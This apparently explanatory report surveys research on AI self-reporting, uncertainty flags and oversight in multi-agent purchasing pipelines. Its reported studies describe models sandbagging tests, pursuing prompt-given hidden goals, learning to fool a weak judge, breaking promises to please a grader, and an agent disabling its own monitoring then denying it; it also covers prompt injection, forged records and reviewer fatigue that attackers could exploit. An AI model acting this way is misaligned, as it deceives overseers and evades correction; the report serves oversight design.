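Barak and colleagues expect an honest admission to usually score higher than a false all-clear, because a model that took a shortcut can point to where it did so, and the judge has only one thing to verify. The argument is weaker when the model reports that nothing went wrong. To catch a false "all objectives met", the judge has to find the fault itself, which can be as hard as grading the original answer. For long or highly technical work, a false all-clear could therefore score as high as an honest admission.

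### What the 4.4% figure measures

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way, then tested it on tasks that differed from its training and tended to provoke misconduct. Averaged over these tests, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time.

That is a share of all runs, so it doesn't show how often the model confesses after misconduct. In 1,000 runs, 4.4% is 44 cases of unreported misconduct. The model confessed half the time if it misbehaved in 88 of those runs, but 90% of the time if it misbehaved in 440. A harness that relies on confessions needs the confession rate among runs with misconduct, because that rate determines how many of the bad runs will get through.

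OpenAI gives such a figure for an experiment with a deliberately weak judge. The tasks set word counts for each sentence, as in the letter, and the judge was poor at counting. During training, the model learned to fool the judge, which detected fewer violations over time. The same judge also graded the confessions, yet the share of violations that the model being trained confessed to rose to nearly 100%. This is good evidence for the tip-line argument, though a wrong word count is unusually easy to prove once someone points it out.

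In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to name an objective it had failed and less likely to say only that it was unsure. The exception was a test for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which a score above 50% would supposedly keep the model from being deployed. After training, the model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not say why.

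Some confessions mentioned the misconduct only under "uncertainties" and did not mark any objective as failed. A person reading them would find those admissions, but a harness that tested only for `"met": false` would miss them. Barak and colleagues note that, with a fixed format, a model may answer the questions it gets honestly and leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

A confession comes after the answer, and OpenAI stresses that confessions reveal misconduct but don't prevent it. If the harness passes on the analyst's comparison before requesting the report, the payment may go out before the report arrives.

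### From factual errors to hidden objectives

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried a simpler method, called self-report fine-tuning, on GPT-4.1. They made 770 training examples by using each of 385 high-school-level factual questions twice, once with a correct answer from the model and once with a false one. In each example, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The training covers both of the model's turns, so the model learns to give false answers as well as to admit them.

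The researchers then gave the model four long tasks, each with a second objective that the system prompt told it to keep secret. In one, the agent booked flights for conference visitors and secretly chose only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model to choose between a statement that it had hidden goals beyond helping the user and a statement that it had none.

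The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden goal. The fine-tuned model almost always did, and it falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden goals admitted with the share of admissions that are correct, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the hidden goal, depending on the task, compared with none before. The model still pursued the hidden goals about as often as it did before training.

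In the hidden-goal tests, asking the model whether it was causing harm worked worst, partly because some of the goals, such as booking overpriced flights, weren't obviously harmful. Li, Phuong and Tan also suspect that earlier training makes models avoid calling themselves "harmful". *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a similar pattern when models predicted their own behaviour from a description of a situation. Their direct answers had almost no correlation with what they did (0.04) and understated harmful behaviour. Asking about AI assistants in general removed most of the understatement. For a flag field, asking the agent which instructions it didn't follow may therefore get more honest answers than asking whether it did harm. Fixed statements also worked better than open questions in the hidden-goal tests, which suits a coded flag.

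The hidden goals came from the prompt, so the results may not apply to goals a model learns in training. Confessing also meant disobeying the system prompt, and fine-tuning made the model less obedient to system prompts in general. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's, the model followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72% before fine-tuning. Li, Phuong and Tan think this drop contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause.

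Researchers have also trained agents to call a reporting tool while misbehaving, and fewer cases of misconduct went undetected (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026, *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*).

### Honesty or thoroughness

Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic has studied similar training, has questioned what these experiments show. He says the training might either correct a model that would otherwise have lied or create a separate channel in which the model is honest even when its ordinary answers are not.

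Marks thinks there is good evidence that training on honest self-reports can correct dishonesty, provided that the model would have lied in the training examples. In his group's experiments, this training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five unrelated tests, three of them on models that the researchers had trained to lie. An experiment in *Spilling the Beans* is consistent with this. GPT-4.1 was already about 99% accurate when asked whether its previous answer was true, so there was almost no dishonesty for training to correct. When Li, Phuong and Tan trained it only on the admissions, and not on the false answers before them, it revealed no details of its hidden goals on any task.

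He finds no clear evidence yet for a separate honest channel. His group tried several ways of setting one up, and none worked better than training the model to be more honest in general. The supposedly honest channel contained the same lies as the ordinary answers.

This leads to Marks's main doubt about confessions, which is that OpenAI's tests encouraged misconduct in the answer but may not have given the model any reason to lie about it afterwards. Barak agreed that the researchers hadn't chosen the tests to provoke dishonest confessions, and that GPT-5 Thinking confesses quite well without special training. When the researchers examined the mistaken confessions, they found no deliberate omissions, either before or after training. Marks concludes that training probably made the reports more thorough, not more honest.

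At first, Marks also suspected that the model had learned which kinds of confessions its judge scored highly. Wu replied that the tests used a different judge, which checked for the specific misconduct in each test, and Marks withdrew the objection. Wu also pointed to the weak-judge experiment, where the model learned to cheat during training but confessed increasingly often. The researchers had not repeated that experiment without the confession reward. Wu expected the confession rate to end up much lower without it, Barak expected the rate to stay flat, and Marks thought it might rise anyway.

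For routine faults, such as the analyst guessing four delivery charges, a more thorough report is as useful to the factory as a more honest one. The difference matters when a model has an incentive to hide a fault, and the confession tests provide little evidence about that case.

More admissions are not always better, because some are false. Wu mentioned that on some tests, confession rates also rose slightly in runs without the misconduct in question. Some models admit to faults too readily even without this training. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four traits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations, in 17.5% to 20% of its answers to relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. If the factory's agents rarely misbehave, false confessions at a rate like Llama's would far outnumber the real reports.

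### Reports written for the grader

A reward for honest reports could also teach a model to write whatever the judge scores highly. The best evidence on how strongly models follow a grader comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished.

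Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. For the early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The gap also widened from the early version to the late one in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a regulatory report.

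The result partly supports confessions. With a grader that supposedly rewards honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one, so a model that follows its grader closely should respond well to a reward for honest reports. But its honesty would depend on what it expects the grader to reward, and Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in a working system as a grader too. They did not test confessions. A direct test would teach one copy of a model that the judge rewards admissions and another that it rewards clean reports, then compare their confessions after the same misconduct.

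A company could also undo the separation of rewards by accident. Suppose the factory later fine-tunes its payment agent to increase the share of orders that go through without human intervention. Every honest report of a double payment would stop an order and lower the agent's score, so the training would again reward it for hiding the mistake.

### Concealed errors and unknown ones

An agent can make a false report without lying. Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent that added code to create missing database tables and said the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent looked again and found that its routine discarded every command it was supposed to run. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent knew its original claim was false.

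Other cases are harder to classify. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that an agent moving a program to a new setup had removed its safety monitoring and then falsely denied this to the user. The agent had considered whether to keep the monitoring, which makes ignorance less likely. OpenAI suggested the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

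Rewarding honesty can help only with faults the model can recognise. OpenAI found that when its model failed to confess, it had nearly always misunderstood the instructions or not noticed its mistake. Li, Phuong and Tan tested the role of belief using questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. Training it to report what it believed about its answers preserved much of the effect on hidden goals, while training it to report the truth, which it didn't believe, mostly removed the effect. The method appears to teach a model to report its beliefs, so when a belief is mistaken, the report is sincere but false.

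When a model can recognize its own misconduct, asking about it afterwards often gets an accurate answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) pressured models into contradicting their own beliefs, then removed the pressure and asked whether the previous answer had been a lie. The models' replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

Checking the records can catch both kinds of false report, because it doesn't depend on what the model knew. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the agent's earlier actions and their results. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points more than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The factory could catch a double payment more cheaply with ordinary code that looks for two payments with the same invoice number.

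## How flags are lost or combined between agents

In the purchasing pipeline, the reader's doubt about supplier C must pass through the analyst and the orchestrator before it can stop the payment agent, and both rewrite what they receive.

### Why a handoff erases doubt

Most handoffs have no place to record how close a decision was, so the analyst's 51-to-49 choice looked the same as a 99-to-1 choice. Shi and colleagues, who named confidence laundering, point out that the receiver can't recover the difference by estimating the uncertainty again. Any method that looks only at the finished output, such as a search query, must give both choices the same score. The receiver might later notice that the search results look thin, but only after it has built on the query.

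It can't rely on the task's difficulty either. Shi and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen-1.5B, on questions that require facts from several sources. Its answers were highly unstable on 78% of questions labelled easy, 82% of those labelled medium and 77% of those labelled hard.

A handoff can leave out an uncertainty even when every statement in it is true. For example, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The film has two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. An agent that finds Zimmer first may report only that he composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. Both statements are true, but they give the agent that writes the final answer no sign that the user could have meant Howard.

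### What a score, a description and an internal state preserve

To measure how much doubt gets through, Shi and colleagues had Qwen-1.5B answer each question 20 times with a web search tool. They grouped the answers by meaning and labelled the model uncertain if the answers were widely scattered. A second component then had to tell the uncertain cases from the certain ones, using the model's answer and at most one extra signal:

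| Signal passed with the answer | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 70% |
| An uncertainty score | 0.67 | 77% |
| A description of the uncertainty in words | 0.79 | 79% |
| The model's internal state | 0.87 | 89% |

The accuracy figures are limited evidence for the written description, because always guessing "uncertain" might have done as well. About 79% of the questions counted as highly uncertain in a related analysis, and the labels here may have been similar. The AUROC figures don't have this problem, but they measure whether the receiver could tell that the answers varied, not whether it could tell that an answer was wrong.

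Shi and colleagues argue that a single number is not enough because it doesn't show whether the receiver should ask the user, search again or try another tool. The results fit this argument: adding a score helped much less than adding a description. But a description has the drawbacks of any free-text caveat. A coded flag with a kind and a subject might keep some of the description's advantage. Shi and colleagues list structured fields as an option but did not test them.

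Shi and colleagues propose passing on part of the model's internal state, either as a few extra vectors in the receiver's input or as stored activations. This requires access to the sender's internals and a receiver that can use them, which the factory would lack if it rented its models from different companies. A person can't read an internal state, and a harness can't test it with a simple rule, so the researchers recommend adding a readable summary where people need to inspect the handoff.

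In *LProp*, a follow-up by the same group (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent hands over several candidate answers, each with a weight and its own internal representation. The receiving agent changes the weights as new evidence arrives. Across two small open models and four benchmarks, this method had a higher AUROC than four alternatives in all eight settings and used the fewest tokens. With Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no questions, for instance, its AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the best alternative.

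Part of this would work without internal states. The reader agent could pass on "per drum, 51%; per pallet, 49%" instead of only "per drum", and the analyst agent could change those probabilities after finding an old invoice. In the *LProp* experiments, however, internal representations improved error recovery beyond what the probabilities alone achieved.

### Warnings lost in delegation

A pipeline can also lose a warning because a weaker model reads the evidence. Wang and Mannby (2026) tested this in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, using Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For each of 180 fictional facts, they put a genuine record in a store of files and planted forged records that contradicted it. A careful reader could notice that the forgeries lacked proper provenance. The orchestrator then had to answer a question about the fact, either by reading the files itself or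 by sending a subagent to read them.

The table shows the results for one type of forgery in Claude Code:

| Who read the files | Who answered | Wrong answers out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 136 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 5 | 75 |
| A second Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5 | 0 |

When Opus 5 opened the forged record itself, it noted the missing provenance in all 180 runs. Haiku's reports included that warning in only 96 of 180 runs. Opus 5, as the orchestrator, adopted the false claim in 54 of the 84 runs where the report omitted the warning (64%), and still did so in 21 of the 96 where the report included it (22%).

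Wang and Mannby caution that this analysis shows only an association. They did not randomly assign which reports kept the warning, so those reports may have differed in other ways. With another type of forgery, only 55 of 180 reports kept the warning. Opus 5 was wrong in 4 of those 55 runs and in 16 of the 125 runs where the warning was lost, which is not a significant difference.

The same-strength control gives better evidence about the cause, because it shows that delegation did no harm when the subagent was as strong as the orchestrator. It reduced wrong answers from 44 to 1 out of 180 in Codex, with a different forgery, and from 553 out of 900 to 11 out of 540 in Wang and Mannby's own simple harness. Delegating to the weaker models was also harmless when the files contained no forgery. However, one type of forgery fooled Codex's orchestrator in all 180 runs even when it read the files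 itself, so a strong reader is not a full defence.

Opus 5 also did less checking when it delegated, averaging 3.2 rounds of tool calls compared with 6.3 when it didn't. Wang and Mannby hypothesize that delegation removes the occasion to verify a claim.

The counts don't show whether Haiku overlooked the missing provenance or noticed it and left it out of the report. A required flag field would help only if Haiku had noticed. Haiku adopted the false claim in 136 runs on its own, so it probably often failed to notice that the provenance was missing.

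Flags an agent has already raised are easier to protect. The factory's harness could use ordinary code to store the reader's flag and attach it to supplier C's offer, so no later model has to copy it.

The harness would also have to preserve what the flag is about. In their survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that a signal can change meaning when it crosses a boundary. In their example of an office assistant, a model's low confidence in a draft becomes a warning to staff that the policy documents are incomplete. In the factory, a doubt about one account number could turn into doubt about the whole offer. They also argue that human oversight cannot restore a signal that the software has lost. An auditor who opened the analyst's table a week later would find a price and an account number, with no sign that the reader had questioned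 either.

### Three rules for combining flags

When several agents raise flags about the same order, the orchestrator or harness has to combine them. It can keep the highest severity, so that "low" and "high" together give "high". It can also keep every kind of flag raised, so if the reader agent flags a possible injection and the analyst agent flags a doubtful price, the order carries both flags.

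Probabilities of separate errors need multiplication. If step *i* goes wrong with probability $p_i$ and the steps are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* steps goes wrong is

$$r=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If each of ten steps has an independent 5% risk of failure, the chance that at least one fails is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Keeping only the highest risk value would give 5%, which is the risk of a single step, not the whole chain.

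The 40% figure holds only if the steps fail independently. If all ten rely on the same reading of a price list and fail only when that reading is wrong, they fail together, and the total risk is 5%. If a misread price list spoils all ten steps 4% of the time, and each step has enough independent risk of its own to bring its total to 5%, the chance of at least one error is about 14%. If no two steps ever failed together, it would be 50%. Knowing only that each step has a 5% risk therefore leaves a range from 5% to 50%.

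Corrections lower the risk too. If each agent in the chain corrects half of the errors it inherits, the risk that the current output is wrong rises from 5% after one step to 7.4% after two, and levels off at about 9.5%. Without corrections, it would keep rising towards 100% as the chain got longer.

Overconfident agents make the combined risk look too low. If each of the ten agents reports a 1% risk when the true risk is 5%, multiplication gives a combined risk of about 10% instead of 40%.

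Repeated flags cause a different error. Suppose the reader reports a 30% chance that a price is wrong, and the analyst copies the flag. If the harness treats the copy as a second possible error, the combined risk rises to 51% without any new evidence. The harness needs the flag's id and original emitter to recognize the copy. Even two independent opinions about the same price shouldn't be combined this way, because the calculation assumes two separate possible errors and there is only one.

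### Following risk through a graph of agents

Real pipelines branch and merge, so an agent may inherit doubts from several others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, extend the multiplication rule to this case. For each output *v*, they calculate

$$r_v=1-(1-u_v)\prod_{p}(1-\alpha_{pv}r_p),$$

where $u_v$ is the agent's uncertainty about its own work, $r_p$ is the total risk of each earlier output *p* that it used, and $\alpha_{pv}$ is the chance that it would accept an error from that output. The agent reports its own acceptance score for each input.

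In one of their cases, three agents work out how many hours each of four painters spent on a mansion. The right answer is 189, but two agents mistakenly divide it by four. A fourth agent, which writes the final answer, reports only 10% uncertainty. It also reports accepting the two wrong answers at 90% each, with risks of 20% and 30%, and the right one at 30%, with a risk of 5%. The combined risk is

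$$1-0.90\times0.82\times0.73\times0.985\approx0.47.$$

The final answer was wrong, and 47% is a far better warning than 10%.

Liu and colleagues tested systems of four agents built on small open models, using maths, medical and programming questions. For final answers, the median relative gain in AUROC over the last agent's own uncertainty was about 7%. When an earlier output was wrong, agents repeated the error in 5% of cases with the lowest acceptance scores and 97% of cases with the highest. Yet in an experiment with Qwen3-8B, assuming full acceptance everywhere reduced the AUROC by only 0.003 to 0.044, so most of the benefit there seems to come from inheriting risk at all, rather than from the acceptance scores.

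Under this rule, a riskier input can never make the output look safer. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, object that besides inheriting or correcting an error, a receiver can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Their method, IE-Prop, learns from past runs how each exchange between two agents affects the risk of error, depending on whether the sender was right or wrong.

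IE-Prop did better than Ganguly and colleagues' own version of PropUQ-MAS in 42 of the 54 comparisons they tabulate for maths and medical questions, but in only 9 of the 18 that used the largest of their three models. IE-Prop needs the receiver's finished output, so the factory could use it to decide which of the analyst's comparisons to redo, but not to warn the analyst before it made one.

*UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method for agents that discuss the same question over several rounds. It averages the confidence of every output in the discussion, measured from token probabilities, and adjusts it according to how confident the other agents were. The averaging alone produced about two-thirds of the improvement over the best alternatives.

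| Method | How it uses earlier doubts | What it needs | AUROC result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PropUQ-MAS | Adds inherited risk, weighted by reported acceptance | An uncertainty estimate and acceptance scores from each agent | Median relative gain of about 7% over the last agent's own uncertainty |
| IE-Prop | Learns how exchanges affect the risk of error | Past runs with known outcomes, and the finished run | About 0.05 higher than a model using only the last agent's text and uncertainty |
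| UMAS | Averages adjusted confidence over all outputs | Token probabilities | About 0.11 higher than the best alternatives |
| LProp | Revises the weights of candidate answers | Access to internal states, and training | Highest of five methods in all eight settings |

The gains aren't directly comparable because each study used different models and baselines. All four methods estimate whether an answer is wrong, and none of the studies tested flags for injections or harm. Averaging those flags would be dangerous. If one agent reports a 90% chance of an injection and nine report 0%, the average is 9%, but the harness should still stop the payment.

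### SEP-1913 and labels that follow the data

For injections and sensitive data, a harness can attach labels to the data instead of estimating one risk for the whole run. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) describes why checking each tool separately isn't enough. An agent may have permission to read from one server and permission to write to another. Each permission is harmless alone, but together they let the agent copy a password between the servers while doing its assigned task. If a label moved with the password, the harness could detect the problem before the agent wrote the password anywhere.

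SEP-1913, the draft from GitHub and OpenAI staff mentioned earlier, would add such labels to MCP. The Model Context Protocol blog traces it to gaps that the two companies found when running MCP in production. A server would label the data it returns, and the client would combine the labels as the session continues:

| Label | What it records | How it combines |
|---|---|---|
| `sensitiveHint` | Low, medium or high sensitivity | The highest level stays for the session |
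| `privateHint` | Private data | Once true, it stays true |
| `openWorldHint` | A connection to outside systems or content | Once true, it stays true |
| `maliciousActivityHint` | Signs of malicious activity | Once true, it stays true |
| `attribution` | Where the data came from | The list of sources grows |

When labels are combined, the draft keeps the highest sensitivity level and takes the union of all other values. The labels contain no probabilities, so combining them involves no multiplication. Requests can also carry labels, which indicate to a server what kind of data a session has already handled.

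The labels have no effect until a client has a policy for them. gyorgy's *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer* gives the example of a rule against sending data marked private to tools marked open-world. The trial toolkit by kapil8811 would support finer rules because it has separate classes for health data, personal data, financial data and credentials, as well as fields for where data may go and how severe an outcome could be.

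As gyorgy, a software developer, points out, these labels are no more trustworthy than MCP's existing hints, because the server writes both.

The client would also have to store the labels. According to *What the MCP 2026-07-28 spec means for zero trust security*, the July version of MCP removed sessions from the protocol, so any request can go to any copy of a server. A rule that sensitivity never falls "within a session" therefore works only if the harness defines when a session begins and ends, and keeps the labels in between.

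### When everything ends up flagged

Labels that can only accumulate are safe but become less useful over time. Suppose the factory runs a whole purchase in one session:

| Step | Labels on the result | Labels on the session afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read supplier A's price list | Low sensitivity, outside content | Low sensitivity, outside content |
| Look up the factory's bank details | High sensitivity, private | High sensitivity, private, outside content |
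| Read supplier C's altered page | Low sensitivity, outside content, malicious activity | High sensitivity, private, outside content, malicious activity |
| Read the factory's public holiday dates | Low sensitivity | No change |

A strict client would now refuse to ask supplier B for a delivery date, because the session contains private data and supplier B is outside the factory. It would also hold a payment to supplier B because of the text on supplier C's page.

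False alarms make this worse. If the reader wrongly flags 5% of clean pages, as in the first numerical example, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 64% after 20 clean pages and 92% after 50. Nearly every long session would then carry an injection flag, which makes consent fatigue more likely.

The factory could label each item instead of the whole session. Ordinary code can do this reliably when it copies a price from one record to another. This is harder with a model, because anything in its context can affect anything it writes. If the analyst reads five suppliers' pages and produces one table, the harness can't determine which cells supplier C's page influenced, so to be safe it would have to flag them all.

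A better arrangement opens each page in a new reader subagent, which starts with an empty context and returns only a few fixed fields. Supplier C's flag then stays with supplier C's offer, and the hostile text never reaches the analyst. This requires more model calls, and the reader may drop details that don't fit the fields, such as a discount for returned drums. Supplier C's price and account number would still be suspect, because the hostile text could have made the reader change either.

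### Who may clear a flag

Under SEP-1913's combination rules, labels only accumulate during a session, so the obvious way to clear them is to start a new one. But if the new session starts from an unlabeled summary of the old one, the labeled data carries over without its labels. The labels have to move with the summary until someone has a reason to remove them.

A check against the original evidence is a good reason to clear an uncertainty flag. In a simulation by Wang and Mannby, five models received reports from a worker that an attacker had tried to mislead. Without the source record, they gave the wrong answer in 95% to 98% of runs, depending on the model. With the record, they made no errors in 780 runs, even though the reports were just as corrupted. In a real harness, delegation led to 15 wrong answers in 40 runs. That number fell to 3 when the subagent had to quote the original record,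 1 when a verifier knew that the files might be unreliable, and 0 when the orchestrator had to read the record itself.

To clear a doubt about supplier C's price, an agent should therefore check the price list, not just reread the analyst's table. If the list is ambiguous, only the supplier can settle the question. Confirming the price doesn't correct decisions that agents made while it was in doubt. If the reader had assumed "per drum" and the supplier says "per pallet", the harness should rerun the comparison as well as clear the flag.

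Having an agent reread the suspect text is a poor way to clear an injection flag, because the text may manipulate that agent too. The evidence should come from a source the attacker doesn't control, such as a phone call to a number already on file or the factory's list of approved accounts. A person or ordinary code should then decide whether to clear the flag. The payment agent should not be able to clear it, because it can't finish its task while the flag is open, which could bias it toward clearing the flag.

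A harm flag should stay open as long as the danger lasts. If an order would overfill the solvent store, its flag can be cleared once code that counts the drums confirms that enough have left. A flag for a double payment should stay open until the refund arrives.

The harness should record who cleared each flag and on what evidence, and tie the decision to the saved copy of the page. If supplier C's page shows a new account number the next day, the old clearance shouldn't cover it.

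PropUQ-MAS in effect lets an agent clear part of a flag by itself, because a low acceptance score reduces the risk the agent inherits. That is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, where the scores closely tracked what agents did, but it would be unsafe for injections. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a severe injection could make an agent both more likely to err and more likely to accept bad input, which breaks the rule's assumption that the two are independent. An analyst agent compromised by the text on supplier C's page could also report that it had rejected that text, which would lower the calculated risk when it should rise.

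## What orchestrators do with a flag

Even when the reader's warning about supplier C arrives intact, the orchestrator or the harness still has to choose a response.

### Six responses

| Response | In the factory's pipeline | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Log the flag and pay | A real problem goes through |
| Verify | Compare the account number with the list of approved accounts | Needs a source that the attacker doesn't control |
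| Retry elsewhere | Give an ambiguous price list to a stronger reader | The second reader may make the same mistake |
| Ask a person | Have the purchasing office phone supplier C | Takes time and attention |
| Pause | Hold the payment until new information arrives | The solvent may come late |
| Block | Drop supplier C's offer | A false alarm costs the factory its cheapest offer |

The harness can combine these, as it did in the first run of the solvent purchase, when it paused the payment and asked a person. A pause needs a default for when nobody answers. For a suspicious account number, the harness should keep holding the payment, but for a small doubt about a price, it could let the order continue.

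Retrying elsewhere suits an uncertainty flag better than an injection flag, because a second agent would read the same hostile text.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) works out when a cheap agent should hand its work to a stronger one. If the cheap agent is right with probability *b* and the stronger one with probability *q*, a mistake costs *L* and the handover costs *γ*, then handing over pays when

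$$b<q-\frac{\gamma}{L}.$$

Suppose a stronger reader reads 95% of price lists correctly and costs $2 to run, and a misread price costs $100. The factory should hand over any list that the first reader has less than a 93% chance of reading correctly. The full rule also counts the cost of having the first reader finish the job, which makes an early handover more attractive.

### When a check is worth its cost

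Let *p* be the probability that a flag is correct, *L* the loss if nobody checks, and *c* the cost of a check that always works. Checking pays when

$$pL>c,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{c}{L}.$$

In the earlier example of 100,000 pages, the reader raised 1,079 flags, of which 80 were correct. Suppose each hostile page would cost the factory 5,000 dollars if nobody checked it, and a 20-dollar phone call always establishes whether a page is hostile. A flag has a 7.4% chance of being correct, well above the threshold of 20/5,000, or 0.4%. Calling about every flag costs 21,580 dollars and prevents losses of 400,000 dollars, even though 999 of the calls are about harmless pages.

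Calling about the unflagged pages would be a waste. Only 20 of the 98,921 are hostile, so each call would prevent about $1 in losses on average.

Checking flags costs more than it saves once the reader flags about 20% of clean pages. It would then raise nearly 20,000 false alarms along with the 80 correct flags, so only about 0.4% of its flags would be correct. The same happens when attacks are rarer. At the rate of injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web, a call about one of this reader's flags would prevent a loss of only about 3 dollars.

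The factory can make fewer calls by waiting until it is about to pay, because an offer the orchestrator has already rejected on price needs no call, even if its page is hostile.

The same rule applies to an agent's confidence in its own decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that an agent with well-calibrated confidence minimises expected cost by escalating whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − *c*/*L*, and that consistent overconfidence or underconfidence raises that cost. If a check costs 20 dollars (*c*) and an error costs 5,000 dollars (*L*), the agent should act alone only when it is at least 99.6% sure. An agent that is right 99% of the time but reports 99.9% would skip 20-dollar checks that would each prevent an expected loss of 50 dollars. Self-reported confidence is rarely accurate enough for such a high threshold.

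### How much a person can check

Human approval is a much less reliable check than the phone call in the example. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt partway through each coding session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

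The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its classifier beats manual approval. Even so, the decline within sessions is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

If a check catches only a share *h* of real problems, it is worth making when *phL* > *c*. Suppose the factory's 20-dollar checks caught the same share of problems as the testers' reviews. At the testers' average catch rate, checking one of the 1,079 flags would avoid about 50 dollars in expected losses, which is more than the check costs. At their catch rate after 50 prompts, it would avoid less than 19 dollars, so the check would not be worth making.

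Human review adds little to a classifier when the reviewer is tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers blocked only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, and 110 commands got past both. Willison points out that the classifier alone would still have let 11% through.

Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

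Sending more decisions to a person can make a pipeline less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a fixed number of reviews and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending the reviewer all 125 proposed actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced that to 42%. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones that also need approval.

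The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan presents it as a reason to study real reviewers. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, unlike Anthropic's testers. Still, the factory should reserve its calls for the flags with the highest expected loss and use ordinary code for any comparison that code can make.

How an orchestrator presents a decision to a person also matters. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or a plan may contain more to disagree with. AWS recommends showing reviewers similar past decisions and explaining each warning in plain language. For supplier C, "this account number differs from the one we paid in March" would be more useful than "injection risk: 0.9".

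### A rule in the harness or a model's judgement

The harness can apply the decision rule in a line of code, or a language model can read the flag and decide what to do. A model can consider things that the rule's author didn't foresee, but it may recognise a risk and carry on anyway.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes this failure in a case with an actual risk flag. An agent handling a refund recognised that an internal flag on the customer called for a specialist review and that it needed to send the case to a supervisor. In runs like this one, recognising the risk didn't reliably constrain the agent's messages and tool calls.

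*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the same gap with exam questions. A correct answer earned one point, declining to answer earned nothing, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty that varied from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models kept answering almost every question, even when told to use their confidence to decide whether to answer.

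The researchers then applied the correct threshold outside the model, using the model's stated confidence. On the hardest questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-mini's average rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But every score stayed below zero, the score for never answering, because the stated confidence was too high. A harness should therefore recalibrate a model's stated confidence before applying a threshold to it.

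*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) is more encouraging about models' ability to act on their doubts. In part of that study, however, the researchers gave the models a confidence threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues' models had to work it out from the penalty.

Without clear instructions, models also differ greatly in how cautious they are. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and told them how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Qwen3.5-9B escalated half the time when that accuracy was about 55%, while Llama 4 Maverick escalated half the time when it was about 92%. If the factory replaced its orchestrator's model, the number of orders reaching the purchasing office could change sharply even with the same instructions.

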